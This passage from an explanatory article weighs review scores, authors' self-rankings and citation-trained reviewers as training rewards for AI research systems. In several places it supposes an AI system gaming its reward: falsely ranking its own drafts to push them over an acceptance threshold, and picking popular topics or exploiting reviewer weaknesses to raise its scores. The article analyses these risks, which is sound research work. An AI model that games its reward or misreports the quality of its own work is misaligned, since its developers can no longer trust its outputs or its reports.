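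The method also can't remove bias that all reviewers share. The 2023 experiment defined a paper's true score as the average that a very large number of reviewers would give it, so any shared preference is part of the true score.

Some evidence suggests that the rankings contain information that reviews lack. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina et al., 2025) tracked citations of 1,527 of the ranked papers for 16 months. It compared each author's top-ranked paper with their lowest-ranked one, then made the same comparison using review scores.

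| Average citations | Top by author's ranking | Bottom by author's ranking | Top by review score | Bottom by review score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

For accepted papers, the advantage of authors' rankings over review scores depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. If each of the 280 authors counts once, removing that paper would leave a gap of about 10 citations for authors' rankings and 11 for review scores. The result for rejected papers is more convincing because no paper with that many citations affects it. Authors may also promote their favourite papers more, which would make their predictions come true.

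These authors knew that their rankings had no consequences, and only 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Weijie Su's *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* proves that honesty is the best strategy under certain conditions. One condition is that an extra point is worth at least as much on a high-scoring paper as on a low-scoring one. An acceptance threshold breaks this condition. If a conference accepts every paper with a 6 or higher, and an author's two papers score 8 and 4, an honest ranking gets one paper accepted. If the author claims that the weaker paper is better, both adjusted scores become 6 and both get in. The *Rejoinder* adds that authors might favour a graduating student's paper or submit low-effort papers to change their rankings.

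ICML chose to use self-rankings cautiously in 2026. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, explain that area chairs learn the size of the gap between the original and adjusted scores, but not its direction. They can look at the reviews again or find another reviewer. The *Rejoinder* says that a randomised experiment at the same conference will test the effect of longer rankings.

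An AI research system could rank its own drafts in the same way, perhaps using its logs to identify failed experiments. No published study appears to have tried this. The adjustment never changes the total of an author's scores, so a system rewarded for its average adjusted score would gain nothing from an honest ranking. If the reward counted drafts above a threshold, the system would have the same reason to give a false ranking as the author with an 8 and a 4.

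### Reviewers trained on later citations

*ReviewGuard* replaces reviewers' opinions with later citations, but only after learning from reviews. Its developers first trained a language model to imitate the reviews and ratings of 16,861 papers. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,567 accepted papers with the reward

10 − 1.8 · |*r* − *c*\*| + bonus

where *r* is the model's rating and *c*\* is the number of citations divided by five, up to a maximum of 10. The bonus is 4 points for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

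They tested the result on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. The table shows how closely three sets of ratings matched the papers' ranking by citations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Papers | Human reviewers | Model trained only on reviews | ReviewGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 most cited | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 218 that became public after June 2024 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

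On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.61. The first row therefore overstates its performance, since nobody can know in advance which papers will be among the most cited. The second row is a fairer test because the underlying model's training data ended in June 2024, so it could not have seen those papers become well known. In that row, most of the lead over human reviewers came from the first stage, before any training on citations. One likely reason is that the model's ratings contain less reviewer noise.

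Citations have their own distortions. Simple predictors using a paper's topic, year, venue, authors and abstract reached 0.53 on the 1,000 most cited papers, slightly better than human reviewers. A system rewarded by such a predictor could learn to raise its score by choosing popular topics. ReviewGuard's developers warn of a feedback loop in which papers with low predicted citations get less attention and so fewer citations. They did not test whether authors could raise ReviewGuard's rating by rewriting a paper, and they recommend it only as an optional flag for editors.

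Comparing papers from the same field and period removes some of these distortions. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on 720,341 such pairs to predict which paper had more citations. The best judge also picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of ICLR pairs. Scores and citations usually agree much less than that, so the ICLR pairs probably had clearly different scores. Still, the result suggests that a judge trained on citations learns many of reviewers' preferences.

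Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as the reward for training a system to propose research ideas. Three language models preferred the trained system's ideas to the original system's 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from an ordinary language model, they did so 73.0% of the time, so training the judge on citations added fairly little. Nobody tested the ideas in experiments.

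### What each design does about the four faults

| Design | Noise | Shared bias | Unchecked claims | Adaptation to the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review filter, then running the code | Affects only which ideas get a test | Can still block unusual ideas | Running the code checks the result | Polish earns a test run and nothing more |
| All-or-nothing match with an accepted idea | Few false rewards, but many missed matches | Remains in the choice of papers | No check on experiments | Harder, but still possible |
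| Limit on training | No change | Slows its effect | No change | Slows it, without a guarantee |
| Held-out human panel | Falls with more reviews | Remains if the panel shares it | Helps if the panel sees code and logs | Reveals large gaps |
| Authors' rankings | Reduces it | Mostly remains | Helps if authors know of flaws and rank honestly | Authors can learn to rank strategically |
| Reviewer trained on citations | Probably reduces it | Adds the biases of citations | Reads only part of the text | Untested for ReviewGuard |

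Several of these designs work better together. For example, a limit on training needs a human panel to show where to set it. Running the code does more to address false claims than any improvement to the scores. Shared bias is the hardest fault to fix because most of the corrections come from the same research community as the reviews.

### Keeping review scores for evaluation only

A stricter position is that developers should never train on review scores and should use them only to measure finished systems. By Goodhart's law, a rise in a score is much better evidence of improvement if training never rewards that score. The low human scores for CycleResearcher's papers were informative because nobody had trained the system on those reviewers' judgments. Lu and colleagues came close to this position when they used their Automated Reviewer to compare versions of the AI Scientist.

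Evaluation still somewhat favors models that exploit a reviewer's weaknesses, since developers keep the versions that score well. But choosing among ten versions by their average scores over many papers does this far less than thousands of training updates do. Developers can reduce the effect further by using a new panel of reviewers for the final comparison.

The objection to using review scores only for evaluation is that something else must then supply the reward. AlphaResearch could have dropped its review filter and still learned from each program's result, perhaps with no loss. A system that writes about a new research question often has no such result to learn from, and a rule against training on reviews might lead its developers to use rewards that are even easier to exploit, such as an untrained language model's opinion. The case for keeping reviews out of the reward is therefore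 strongest where most of the work can be judged by running code or checking a proof. Elsewhere, a review score could still help to reject clearly weak drafts. The *Rejoinder* similarly says that AI should "raise the floor, not set the bar" in conference reviewing.
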